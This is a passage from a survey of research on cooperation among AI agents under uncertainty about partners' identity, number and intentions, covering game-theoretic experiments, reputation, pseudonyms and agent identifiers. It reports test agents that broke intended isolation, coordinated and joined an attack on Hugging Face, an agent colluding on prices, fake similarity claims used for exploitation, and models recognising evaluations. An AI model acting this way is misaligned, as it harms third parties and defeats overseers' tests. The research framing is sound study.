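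In a third experiment, four real copies of one model played together with the same prompt. When the prompt named the model, copies of Claude Sonnet 4 told to be collective and copies of Qwen3 told to be selfish each gave up to 2.5 points more. GPT-4o showed no significant change. The prompt named the other players correctly this time, but the models couldn't have known that in the first round, so the larger group is a more likely reason why Claude's reaction reversed. A model's reaction to its own name in one set-up therefore doesn't reliably predict its reaction in another.

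### A stated percentage of similarity

Kundu and colleagues gave each model a percentage score for how similarly it and the other agent reason about the same strategic problem, instead of the other agent's name. They also told the model that both agents saw this score and that each was trying to maximise its own points. Nine models played the single prisoner's dilemma described above, each answering ten times at each score.

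When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. As the stated score rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the models responded in four ways:

| Models | Cooperation as stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rose from none to full cooperation, which they reached at scores between 60 and 80 per cent |
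| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaked at 70 per cent when similarity was 80 per cent, then fell back to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Stayed at zero |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both actions throughout, with a slow rise |

The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own points, not the other agent's welfare. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat its partner as a separate decision-maker and concluded, as a causal decision theorist would, that defection was best even at a score of 100 per cent. Other models treated the score as the chance that the partner would make the same choice.

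Kundu and colleagues turn this reasoning into an equilibrium concept. Suppose everyone plays strategy s and one player considers switching to s′. She expects each co-player to make the same switch with probability b and otherwise to continue with s. In a two-player game, s is an equilibrium if

u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, b·s′ + (1 − b)·s)

for every s′. With b = 0, this is a Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. With b = 1, the players must use whichever shared strategy is best for both. Starting from mutual defection, a switch to cooperation is worth 2b instead of 1. Starting from mutual cooperation, a switch to defection is worth b + 3(1 − b) instead of 2. Both calculations have their turning point at b = 1/2, so above that value only cooperation is stable.

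This threshold is lower than the 3/4 in the evidential argument because the percentage here is the chance that the partner follows a switch, rather than the chance that the two choices match. A partner who doesn't follow a switch to cooperation keeps defecting. With scores in steps of 10, a model should cooperate from 60 per cent if it uses the switching meaning and from 80 per cent if it uses the matching one, which are the two ends of the range in the table. An early version of the prompt, which only called the agents X per cent similar, produced at least three incompatible interpretations.

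Changing the payoffs is a good test of whether the models really do such calculations. When Kundu and colleagues added 3 points to a player's payoff whenever the other player cooperated, the theoretical threshold fell from 50 to 20 per cent. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost fully once the score reached about 10 to 30 per cent. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10, which leaves the threshold unchanged, made no real difference.

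Other results fit the theory less well. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve in a three-player public goods game, although the threshold there is again one half.

### Scores that carry no information

Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. This suggests that merely mentioning similarity can affect a model.

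In a further test, Kundu and colleagues told five models where the score came from. Seven of the sources were established tests of things like moral judgement, personality and expert knowledge, one was a set of prisoner's dilemmas, and two were random die rolls and coin tosses. Two agents' agreement on coin tosses is no evidence of how either will play, and the prompt encouraged the models to consider how relevant the source was. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the random scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the random score was 100 per cent. Gemini and Claude cooperated at high random scores much as they did at high scores from relevant tests. Claude's cooperation no longer fell at scores above 80 per cent once the prompt named a source.

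An agent that responds to such scores is easy to exploit. A shop's agent could claim to be 95 per cent similar to the buyer's agent and then defect. If the buyer's agent believed the claim, it would get 0 points in the game above and the shop's agent would get 3. Exploitative agents can make the claim as easily as honest ones and have as much reason to, just as a weak state in Fearon's account of war has reason to claim to be strong. Kundu and colleagues warn against relying on similarity signals that nobody can verify.

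Similarity between models is hard to measure properly. Scores computed from how often two models gave the same answers depended on the questions. With scores based on moral questions or personality tests, models achieved about 72 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation. Scores based on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult knowledge test, were low, and models achieved almost none of the gain. But when models read each other's answers and explanations from the same exam and judged the similarity themselves, they gave much higher scores and achieved about 62 per cent of the gain.

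That overestimate helped because the partners were often willing to cooperate too. It would hurt against a partner that writes agreeable explanations and then defects. Even an honest test score may not predict how an agent will behave later, because after the agent passes the test, a developer could instruct it to exploit whoever it meets.

### The same partner or a new one

An agent that keeps meeting the same partner can reward cooperation without knowing what the partner is. *CoopEval* measured how much of this depends on the partner staying the same. Six models played four social dilemmas against each other under several arrangements. A score of 0 means the payoff from universal defection, and 1 means the payoff from full cooperation:

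| Arrangement | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | No history and no later rounds | 0.07 |
| Repetition | The same partner each round, with the last three rounds shown | 0.59 |
| Reputation, short record | A new partner each round, with that partner's recent games shown | 0.32 |
| Reputation, long record | The same, plus the recent games of the partner's earlier partners | 0.23 |
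| Mediation | Players can let a mediator choose for them | 0.70 |
| Contracts | Players can agree on payments that depend on their actions | 0.80 |

The repetition and reputation conditions both had an 80 per cent chance of another round and let models see three rounds back. Yet changing partners reduced the score by almost half with the short record and by more with the long one. In theory, the long record can sustain full cooperation if the game is likely enough to continue.

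The models seem to have had trouble interpreting a stranger's past. In the reputation games, 58 per cent of their explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies. The models even cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet. A recorded defection may have been a justified punishment, and the models had no agreed rule for telling justified defections from unjustified ones. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde gives the lack of a shared norm as one possible reason for the low scores and warns that the scores apply to these designs, not to reputation in general. Outside a sandbox, reputation also fails if a party can discard a bad record by taking a new name.

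Mediation and contracts require less knowledge of the partner. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose a mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then earns 2 instead of 1 if the partner also delegates, and the same as defecting if the partner doesn't. Under a contract that makes a defector give the other player 2 points, cooperating always earns 2 and defecting always earns 1. In either case, an agent can choose well without knowing whether its partner is a person, a copy or a stranger, as long as somebody enforces the arrangement.

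*CoopEval* also simulated what happens if users gradually switch to the models that earn the most. The score rose to at least 0.99 with repetition, mediation or contracts, but fell to 0.02 without any of them. The simulation didn't cover reputation.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* compares how often people and five small open models cooperate with fixed and shuffled partners. In a 2022 experiment with 100 rounds, people cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time on average with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent with shuffled partners. Most of the models' cooperation rates hardly changed. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both conditions, Gemma 7B's rate fell only from 93 to 88 per cent, and Falcon 7B's stayed above 87 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated somewhat more with shuffled partners, and Phi Mini's rate rose from 28 to 50 per cent.

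Each model played only one 100-round game per condition, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The shuffled condition also removed the model's record of its opponent's moves and gave it an opponent without memory. Phi may have cooperated more because it no longer saw any defections to punish. Still, a model that cooperates in all 200 rounds can't be doing so because it expects to meet the same partner again. Changing partners clearly affected the models in *CoopEval*, which were larger and mostly newer.

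### People facing a possible machine

In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's behaviour depends on what they think their partner is. Thirty people each played three 50-round prisoner's dilemmas, supposedly against a human, a rule-based AI and a language model, but the opponent was always GPT-4 Turbo. Participants cooperated in 54.0 per cent of rounds with the supposed human, 47.5 per cent with the rule-based AI and 47.7 per cent with the language model. They also took longer to decide when they thought they were playing a person. Most of the difference in cooperation came from the 15 men, but that group is too small to support firm conclusions about gender.

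For *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger preregistered experiment with 3,552 people. Fairness, trust, trustworthiness, cooperation and coordination all declined when a language model made the partner's decisions. According to *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026), these declines occurred only when participants knew the model was deciding, not when they were unsure whether they faced a person or an AI.

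Atella-Suri and Kube also describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which people cooperated more with bots than with other people, until they learned that they were playing a bot. An operator that wants cooperation may therefore have a reason to hide that its agent is a machine. But people can also cooperate with a counterpart they know is a machine. In the experiment by Duffy and colleagues, most students did so when the game was likely to continue, although they also knew the computer's strategy.

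Atella-Suri and Kube's own experiment studied a less direct kind of uncertainty, in which people make all the decisions but some may consult an AI. Participants from a University of Bonn pool played in groups of four. The comparison below covers 161 people who were not allowed to use AI. Half knew that nobody in their group was allowed to use it, and the other half knew that some members might.

Everyone played two games once. In a public goods game, each person had 20 tokens, and each contributed token returned 0.4 to every member. In a weakest-link game, each person divided 20 hours between a private and a shared project and earned

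20 − g + 1.6 × (the lowest contribution in the group),

where g is the person's own contribution to the shared project. As in a stag hunt, everyone does best if all contribute fully, but an hour is wasted if another member contributes less.

| Average | Nobody may use AI | Others may use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens contributed | 9.53 | 7.39 |
| Tokens expected from others | 7.79 | 7.28 |
| Hours contributed | 12.62 | 10.40 |
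| Hours expected from others | 11.38 | 9.41 |

Contributions fell by 22 per cent in the public goods game and 18 per cent in the weakest-link game. (The paper gives 29 and 21 per cent because it divides by the lower figures.) Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted the fall in the first game but expected a rise in the second, where good advice should help a group coordinate.

Lower expectations can explain the weakest-link result. In the public goods game, people expected almost the same from others as before but thought others would consider a smaller contribution appropriate. They also felt less close to group members who might use AI. The evidence is moderate, since the fall in the public goods game only just reached statistical significance in a one-sided test. An earlier study by Shen and colleagues found no significant change in overall cooperation when one side had an AI assistant.

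The participants' caution was reasonable with some assistants but not with others. Atella-Suri and Kube asked two models for advice on these games 100 times each. In the public goods game, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing 95 times, while Gemini 3 Fast did so 43 times and recommended contributing everything 54 times. In the weakest-link game, ChatGPT recommended zero hours 81 times and Gemini recommended all 20 hours 95 times. A participant who knew only that others might use AI couldn't tell which advice the others would get.

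## Not knowing how many participants there are or who counts as one

The people in Atella-Suri and Kube's experiment knew that each group had four members, but not whether the others would consult an AI. A laptop buyer's agent may not even know how many other buyers want the same laptop. If it can see ten accounts bidding, they could all belong to one buyer.

### A random number of players

Myerson (1998), in *Population uncertainty and Poisson games*, developed a way to analyse games in which the number of players is itself random. In a Poisson game with a mean of m players, the chance of exactly k players is

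e⁻ᵐ mᵏ / k!.

Myerson showed that only Poisson games combine two convenient properties. A player learns nothing from taking part about how many others there are, and the number of players who choose one action is independent of the number who choose another.

A volunteer's dilemma shows how a random number of players can affect a game. Suppose a street lamp is broken and one report will get it repaired. The repair adds 4 to every neighbour's payoff, and reporting subtracts 1 from the reporter's payoff. Each neighbour would report the lamp if nobody else would, but would prefer that someone else did.

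If all the neighbours act with the same probability p, reporting and waiting must be equally good in equilibrium. Reporting gives 3 for certain. Waiting gives 4 unless nobody else reports, so the chance that nobody else reports must be 1/4. With exactly four others,

(1 − p)⁴ = 1/4, so p = 0.293.

If the number of others is Poisson with mean four, the number who report is Poisson with mean 4p, and the chance that it is zero is e⁻⁴ᵖ. Then

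e⁻⁴ᵖ = 1/4, so p = 0.347.

Uncertainty about the number of neighbours raises p, the probability that each one reports, because losing potential helpers changes the chance that nobody else reports more than gaining the same number does. If p is 0.293, that chance is 50 per cent with two others, 25 per cent with four and 12.5 per cent with six. If two and six are equally likely, it averages about 31 per cent, although the average number of others is still four. Waiting is then riskier, so neighbours report more often until the chance falls back to 25 per cent.

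The extra reports don't make the neighbours better off, since each still averages 3. Uncertainty may even prevent a better arrangement. Five neighbours who know each other can agree that one of them always reports, for an average of 3.8 each. Hillenbrand and Winter (2017) point out in *Volunteering under Population Uncertainty* that this fails if the chosen volunteer may not be there.

### People in groups of unknown size

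Hillenbrand and Winter tested the theory with 438 people in Bonn. If at least one member of a group volunteered, everyone in it received 10 euros, and each volunteer paid 4 or 5 euros. Participants chose their own probability of volunteering, and in two of the three conditions they didn't know the size of their group:

| Possible group sizes, equally likely | Predicted, cost of 4 | Predicted, cost of 5 | Actual average |
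|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36% | 29% | 41% |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 39% | 31% | 53% |
| 1, 3 or 5 | 58% | 39% | 61% |

Uncertainty increased volunteering, as predicted, but probably not for the predicted reason. In theory, uncertainty makes people volunteer more because each person is more likely to be the only one who will. But participants who thought they were likely to be the only volunteer volunteered less, and those who expected others to volunteer did so more. Lowering the cost of volunteering made no significant difference. *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025), a later field experiment with more than 2,000 online workers, found that even changing the team size had no effect on volunteering.

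Uncertainty about group size can also reduce cooperation. If a project needs three contributors and the group may have only two members, a contribution may be wasted. Hillenbrand and Winter cite a 2004 experiment by Winton Au in which people cooperated less in a game of this kind when they didn't know the group's size, and some held back because they feared it was too small. The other experiments they review had mixed results. Contributions fell in an ordinary public goods game and didn't change in a non-linear one, but people took less from a shared resource.

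*Population Uncertainty in Contests* (Myerson and Wärneryd, 2006) applies the theory to conflict. It proves that contestants spend less in total when their number is uncertain, provided there is always at least one. Suppose the prize is worth 90 and each contestant's chance of winning is their share of the total spending. Three contestants who know their number spend 20 each, or 60 in total. If there are equal chances of one contestant or five, each spends 12, for an average total of 36. A contestant who turns out to be alone would have won with almost no spending.

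### One participant with many names

Even if an agent can count the names in a market, one participant may be using several of them. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied a large community whose members meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma each round. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 point and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a share α of the members. Everyone can see the record of every name.

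If members can't change their names, they can all cooperate with newcomers and punish anyone who has just cheated. But if they can change names freely, a member can cheat for the extra point and return as a newcomer, with whom everyone cooperates.

The community can prevent this by treating newcomers badly. Newcomers cooperate, while established members sometimes defect against them. With α = 0.1, established members must do this about 58 per cent of the time. A cheat who returns under a new name then loses as much on average as he gained. Honest newcomers pay the same price because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. Since everyone starts as a newcomer, everyone pays, and the average payoff falls from 1 to

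1 − α/(2 − α),

or about 0.95 when α is 0.1. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does significantly better in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes. In a real market, the price might be that a new shop has to sell its laptops for less. Charging for names would avoid the mistreatment, but a fee high enough to deter wealthy cheats could keep poorer members out.

A participant can also use several names at once. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) examines auctions in which each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the value the others receive. This rule makes honest bidding the best choice if each participant uses only one name.

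Suppose Ann would pay 7 for each of two tickets, and Ben would pay 12 for the pair but nothing for one. Each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because of its bid. If Ann bids under one name, she wins both tickets and pays 12, the value that Ben loses. If she bids 7 for one ticket under each of two names, she still wins both but pays only 10 in total. If either name were removed, Ben would win the pair, which he values at 12, and the other name would lose a ticket valued at 7, so each name pays the difference of 5.

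Bidding under false names can also send the tickets to the wrong person. Suppose Ann values each ticket at 5, so Ben should get them. If she bids 11 under each name, she wins both tickets and pays 1 for each.

Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction of this kind can always give the goods to those who value them most and also make honest bidding under one name the best strategy for everyone. Both are possible under some conditions, such as when the goods are identical and no bidder values an additional unit more than the previous one. Ben doesn't meet this condition because the first ticket is worth nothing to him and the second is worth 12.

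### Copies, accounts and the people behind them

Ann is clearly one player, however many names she uses. It is less obvious how to count AI agents, and how they are counted can change the game.

The first section's public goods game has four accounts and a multiplier of 1.6, so each contributed point returns 0.4 to every account. If four people own one account each, each does better by keeping the points. Someone who owns two accounts gets back only 0.8 per point, so she should keep her points too. With three accounts, the return is 1.2, so a selfish owner should contribute everything. An observer who sees full contributions from all four accounts can't tell whether four people are cooperating or one person owns all four.

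Copies of one model that work for different people are separate players, because each person has their own payoff. But in the street-lamp game, five copies with identical instructions and no randomness couldn't choose one volunteer without something to tell them apart.

An agent and the person directing it are one player if the agent only carries out orders. If the agent has discretion and may use it against the person's wishes, counting them as two players makes more sense. The difference matters when others decide whom to punish. If a shop owner told her agent to cheat, a replacement agent will probably cheat too, so buyers should distrust the owner. If the agent cheated against her instructions, replacing it may solve the problem.

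### Agents, types and tasks that come and go

In the street-lamp game, the number of players is uncertain but doesn't change. Research on open agent systems deals with changes while the agents are at work. *PLATO* (2026) distinguishes three kinds:

- **Agent openness:** agents join or leave.
- **Type openness**, which *PLATO* calls frame openness: an agent's goals, preferences or abilities change.
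- **Task openness:** tasks appear or disappear.

*Individual Planning in Open and Typed Agent Systems* gives the example of firefighting units that run out of water and leave for a while, perhaps without being able to tell the others. The same fire could involve the other two kinds of openness if a robot were damaged and could no longer climb, or if a second fire started nearby.

An open system can have a known number of participants. In Friedman and Resnick's community, members come and go but the total stays the same, and the difficulty is that nobody knows which newcomers are really new. Type openness can cause the reverse problem. If a shop replaces the model behind its account, buyers see a familiar name with a long record, but that record may be a poor guide to how the new model will behave.

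Most earlier research avoided these problems. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) surveys methods for predicting what other agents will do, and nearly all the work it covers assumes that the same agents are present from start to finish.

### Two wrong assumptions about population in 2026

Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026, was supposed to be for AI agents only. Its population depends on what one counts:

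| What to count | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered agents | Over 1.5 million |
| Agents that posted or commented | About 185,000 |
| Human accounts operating the registered agents | About 17,000 |
| Frequent posters that seemed to follow an automatic schedule | About 1,500 |

The first two figures are from *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026). The others are from *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), which takes the number of human accounts from the security company Wiz. The figures cover different periods, but the gaps between them are far too large for that to explain. Each human account had an average of 88 registered agents, so agreement among dozens of agent accounts might reflect one person's views.

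Li tried to separate autonomous agents from those that people were prompting. The software behind the agents normally activates them at regular intervals, so Li divided the standard deviation of the time between each account's posts by the average time. Li classed accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were in the autonomous group, 54.8 per cent were in the human-influenced group and the rest were in between.

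This is indirect evidence, since a person can schedule posts and an autonomous agent can post irregularly. After a 44-hour shutdown, accounts with irregular timing returned first, which Li treats as support for the method. But operators had to reconnect their agents by hand, so an early return may show only that an operator was paying attention. Even an agent that posts with perfect regularity isn't fully independent, because people write the files that determine how Moltbook's agents behave, as *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public posts alone can't show how much came from people and how much from the agents.

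On Moltbook, the number of accounts greatly overstated the number of independent participants. In a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, by contrast, some tests had more participants than intended, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work in isolation, as the only participant in its own test. Instead, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

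Testing a single agent isn't enough to predict what such a group will do. METR found that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some of them risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. This resembles a volunteer's dilemma, even though the agents should have had no others to help. Some agents also met others with the same task, called them "exact duplicates", and formed teams with them. All of these agents ran on a few models, so counting models would have missed most of the participants.

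### Identifiers for agents

Several proposals would make participants easier to count by giving agents identifiers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) would attach an identifier to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests identifiers could also link the helpers an agent creates to the original agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours cryptographic identifiers that are unique without a central registry, and notes that a version tag isn't enough because all agents from one release may share it.

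A version tag makes a thousand copies look like one participant, while an instance identifier makes them look like a thousand. If a user can get a new instance identifier by starting a new chat, the identifier is an easily replaced pseudonym. Preventing false-name bids requires linking instances to the person or company behind them.

That link creates a privacy problem. If every agent carried its user's identity, shops could combine a buyer's purchases into a profile. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users. Friedman and Resnick give the example of an online support group for people with AIDS, which couldn't function if members had to reveal who they were.

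Their own proposal gives each person one permanent pseudonym per community, with no visible link to their real name. An intermediary checks the person's identity and whether they already have a pseudonym in that community. It then signs the new pseudonym without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Other members can verify the signature, but neither they nor the intermediary learn whose pseudonym it is. The intermediary could still guess if a new pseudonym appeared just after a request, so members should wait a random time before using theirs.

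Such a pseudonym would let a laptop buyer build a good record in one market without revealing her purchases elsewhere. She could run a hundred agents there, but they would all share the pseudonym and its reputation. Other members would know that the agents represented one person, but not how many agents there were or which messages she had written herself.

Nobody has yet shown that agent identifiers work at scale. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, it is too early to tell whether they will be effective or practical, and any real system will have to deal with cost, tampering and evasion.

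## What a cooperation score measures when the rules are stated in full

A laptop buyer who can identify the shop's agent still doesn't know how it will treat hers. She might look up how often its model cooperates in experiments, most of which state nearly all the rules. That score counts choices, and an agent's choice depends on both what it wants and what it expects others to do. Economists call these its preferences and beliefs. An agent that chooses as well as it can picks the action a that maximises

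Σ b(s) · v(a, s),

where b(s) is the probability it gives to the co-player's strategy s, and v(a, s) is the value it places on the result. Many combinations of b and v lead to the same choice. A sandbox supplies much of b by describing the game and sometimes the partner, while an agent in an open setting has to rely on its own assumptions.

### Two agents with the same score

Suppose two agents play separate prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both agents read in the prompt that the game continues after every round with probability 0.6, and that each agent's partner plays grim trigger, which means the partner cooperates until the agent defects and then defects in every later round.

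The first agent is an altruist that values each point its partner earns as much as 0.8 points of its own. If its partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 5.4 to it and defecting is worth 5. If its partner defects, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting is worth 1.8. It therefore cooperates whatever its partner does.

The second agent, a strategist, counts only its own points. It earns 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5 on average if it always cooperates, and 5 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 6.5 if it always defects, so it also cooperates in every round. Both agents score 100 per cent.

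If neither player can see the other's moves until the game ends, the partner can no longer punish a defection. The strategist therefore defects in every round, while the altruist still cooperates.

The agents can also behave differently from each other if the moves are visible but the partner's strategy is hidden. Suppose the strategist thinks its partner plays grim trigger with probability q and otherwise always defects. Cooperating until the partner defects earns 7.5 against grim trigger and 1.5 against a defector. Always defecting earns 6.5 against grim trigger and 2.5 against a defector, so the strategist cooperates only if q is above one half.

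| What the agent knows | Altruist | Strategist |
|---|---|---|
| Partner plays grim trigger and sees every move | Always cooperates | Always cooperates |
| Neither player sees past moves | Always cooperates | Always defects |
| Partner's type hidden, q = 0.6 | Always cooperates | Cooperates until the partner defects |
| Partner's type hidden, q = 0.4 | Always cooperates | Always defects |
| Partner always defects | Always cooperates | Always defects |

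The altruist may not be the better agent to hire. In the last row, it gets nothing while its partner gets 5 points a round, and the person it represents may not want to be that generous.

A fully specified game with a known last round can separate agents that cooperate only for strategic reasons from those that cooperate for other reasons, because a strategist has no reason to cooperate in that round. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that some recent models kept cooperating to the end of 20-round prisoner's dilemmas, while others systematically defected in the last round. An average over all 20 rounds would largely hide this difference, since one defection lowers the average by only 5 percentage points.

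Scores near the maximum are common. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of identical agents shared tokens without communicating. Claude cooperated 100 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 99.7 per cent and Gemini 96 per cent. Gemini cooperated least often but gave the most, an average of 12 of its 20 tokens compared with about 10 for the others.

### Cooperation out of habit

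Some agents seem to cooperate for reasons other than altruism or trust. In one version of Huynh and colleagues' climate game, described earlier, missing the target had no consequences. Contributing in that version costs the player money and helps nobody, so neither motive can explain it, but four of the five models still contributed. Three gave between 18 and 21 of their 40 units, and Grok 4.20 gave about 37.

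Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and groups of Grok 4.20 both reached the target in every game at every risk level, so they have the same success rate. But the Grok groups kept contributing to the pool after it was full, and ended with an expected payoff of 5 units per player, compared with 20 for the Gemini groups.

De Melo and colleagues used a harmony game, in which cooperating earns more whatever the other player does, to test whether agents understood the rules. An agent that defects in this game may have misunderstood it, and is probably not being selfish or suspicious, because defecting serves neither motive. Newer models, which reason before they answer, cooperated almost uniformly, while older ones did so less reliably.

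Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, try to separate these explanations statistically. They estimate how much a model cares about its own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment, along with how short-sighted it is, how often it repeats its last move and how often it chooses at random. The models adopted 24 preference profiles, played three social dilemmas and took 15 standard tests of preferences. Preferences measured by the tests didn't consistently predict play in the dilemmas, but estimates from play in one dilemma had some predictive value for the others.

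This is encouraging, but the method can value each action only by assuming how the partner will behave. If an agent expects the partner to behave differently, its unusual belief may appear in the estimates as an unusual preference.

### Tilli's case against cooperation scores

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Tilli argues from four premises that cooperation in such experiments is not enough evidence to expect cooperation in the real world.

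A move in a prisoner's dilemma is easy to classify as cooperative, but the game is so simple that it is hard to generalise from it to a complicated negotiation. In a more realistic scenario, success is harder to interpret as cooperation because it may reflect general reasoning ability. These problems are a stronger objection to using a score to forecast an agent's behaviour than to using a game to find out what affects its choices.

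Models are sensitive to framing, and they have probably seen the classic games in training. When Long and Teplica reworded their prompts, their results mostly shrank or reversed. But not every model is equally sensitive. In the climate game, two rewordings hardly changed the average contributions of four of the five models.

Current agents are not very strategic. If an agent cooperates because it can't work out how to gain from defecting, its score gives false reassurance about more capable successors. That first premise has weakened since Tilli wrote, because GPT-6 Sol made more self-serving counteroffers when it learned the other side's values. But several models in the climate game could say which plan had the higher payoff and didn't follow it, so being able to calculate payoffs doesn't guarantee strategic play.

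Finally, a model may recognise that the experiment is a test and behave differently as a result. Tilli considers this especially likely when the scenario is very unlike the settings where people now use agents.

She proposes measuring properties of agents instead. Researchers would study how each property affects interactions, and separately test to what extent a given agent has it. The properties she lists include altruism, trustworthiness, exploitability and "baseline assumptions", meaning what an agent assumes about the unknown properties of others. In the example above, the strategist's baseline assumption is q.

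An experimenter could use bets to measure q, the probability the agent assigns to an unknown partner cooperating in the first round. The agent would choose between getting 10 points if the partner cooperates and getting 10 points with a stated probability. If it switches to the stated probability once that passes 40 per cent, it acts as though q were about 0.4. The choice affects only the agent's own points, so altruism shouldn't influence it. As with Ellsberg's urns, also offering a bet on the partner defecting would show whether the agent simply dislikes unknown odds.

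Framing and recognition can also distort tests of properties. Tilli replies that researchers can measure one property with many different tasks, so the result depends less on any one of them. She also accepts that the approach may be sensitive to how researchers define the properties, and that simulated dilemmas are useful for checking predictions. For instance, a researcher who had measured q at 0.4 could predict that the strategist would defect against a stranger, then run the game to check.

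### What control makes possible

Project Deal's agents faced several unknowns at once, so nobody can tell which of those unknowns left items unsold. A controlled game can answer that kind of question because the experimenter changes only one thing, as in the experiments on disclosure and stated similarity. Kundu and colleagues also found that their theory of similarity fitted models' choices better when the models reasoned for longer.

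*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) used the same approach to study expectations about the future. Some prompts gave a fixed number of rounds, and others gave the probability that the game would continue after each round. For example, a game that continues with probability 0.75 lasts four rounds on average, the same length as a fixed four-round game, but its players don't know which round will be the last.

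*AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* (Chen, Hansen and Lu) proposes using controlled games to screen models before deployment. An evaluator would vary the payoffs, roles and wording, then find the utility function that best explains the model's choices. Economists call this revealed preference. The evaluator could compare this function with the functions estimated for people and use it to predict the model's choices under new payoffs.

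GPT-4o, for example, played 18 scenarios in each of 50 sessions. Its estimated dislike of being ahead was 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people, and its estimated dislike of being behind was 0.18, close to the human level. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, exploiting a cooperator would be worth 5 − 0.67 × 5 = 1.65 to GPT-4o, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. For a person with the average human value, exploitation would be worth 3.8.

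A fitted function can still miss important parts of a model's behavior. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2025), the study behind these estimates, found that GPT-4o as second mover kept cooperating even after the first mover had defected, when it no longer had to guess what its partner would do. A player who dislikes being behind should defect at that point, because she would prefer 1 point each to 0 for herself and 5 for the other player. GPT-4o's choices also changed very little when the payoffs changed.

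Chen and colleagues accept that a profile is useful only if it predicts behaviour beyond the games used to estimate it. When the same GPT-4o was prompted not to undermine profits in a simulated market, it cooperated with a rival seller by gradually raising its price to the monopoly level, and sometimes above it. A buyer wouldn't want a shop's agent to cooperate this way.

Control also gives some protection against models that recognise the tests. Chen and colleagues suggest drawing tests from a very large set of payoffs, wordings and institutional settings, and treating it as a warning sign if a model plays fair regardless of the payoffs. The four models that paid to prevent a harmless outcome would fail this check.

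### A complete rule sheet as a sign of a test

People rarely receive a table of everyone's payoffs before they negotiate, so a model that finds one in its prompt has evidence that it may be in an experiment, as well as information about the game. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) used a rule sheet that listed every payoff, explained which choices would earn more, and referred to the screen players would see "during the experiment".

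A model can infer that it is being tested even without such a giveaway. Suppose half of a model's conversations are tests, and a full payoff table appears in 20 per cent of tests but only 0.1 per cent of real conversations. With these invented figures, a model that sees the table should be 99.5 per cent sure that it is in a test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested.

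*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real conversations. It built on work by Needham and colleagues (2025), who used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Both studies measure the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5. The best of the nine models in the 2025 study scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

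Li and colleagues used 413 newer test transcripts and 333 real ones, and chose the questions that worked best for each model. The 12 models they tested scored between 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Each company's newest model scored highest among that company's models. The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

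Two of their questions were whether a slightly wrong answer would harm anyone in the real world and whether the person asking already seemed to know what a good answer would look like. A game with unnamed options and points that can't be exchanged for anything would give a model strong clues about both.

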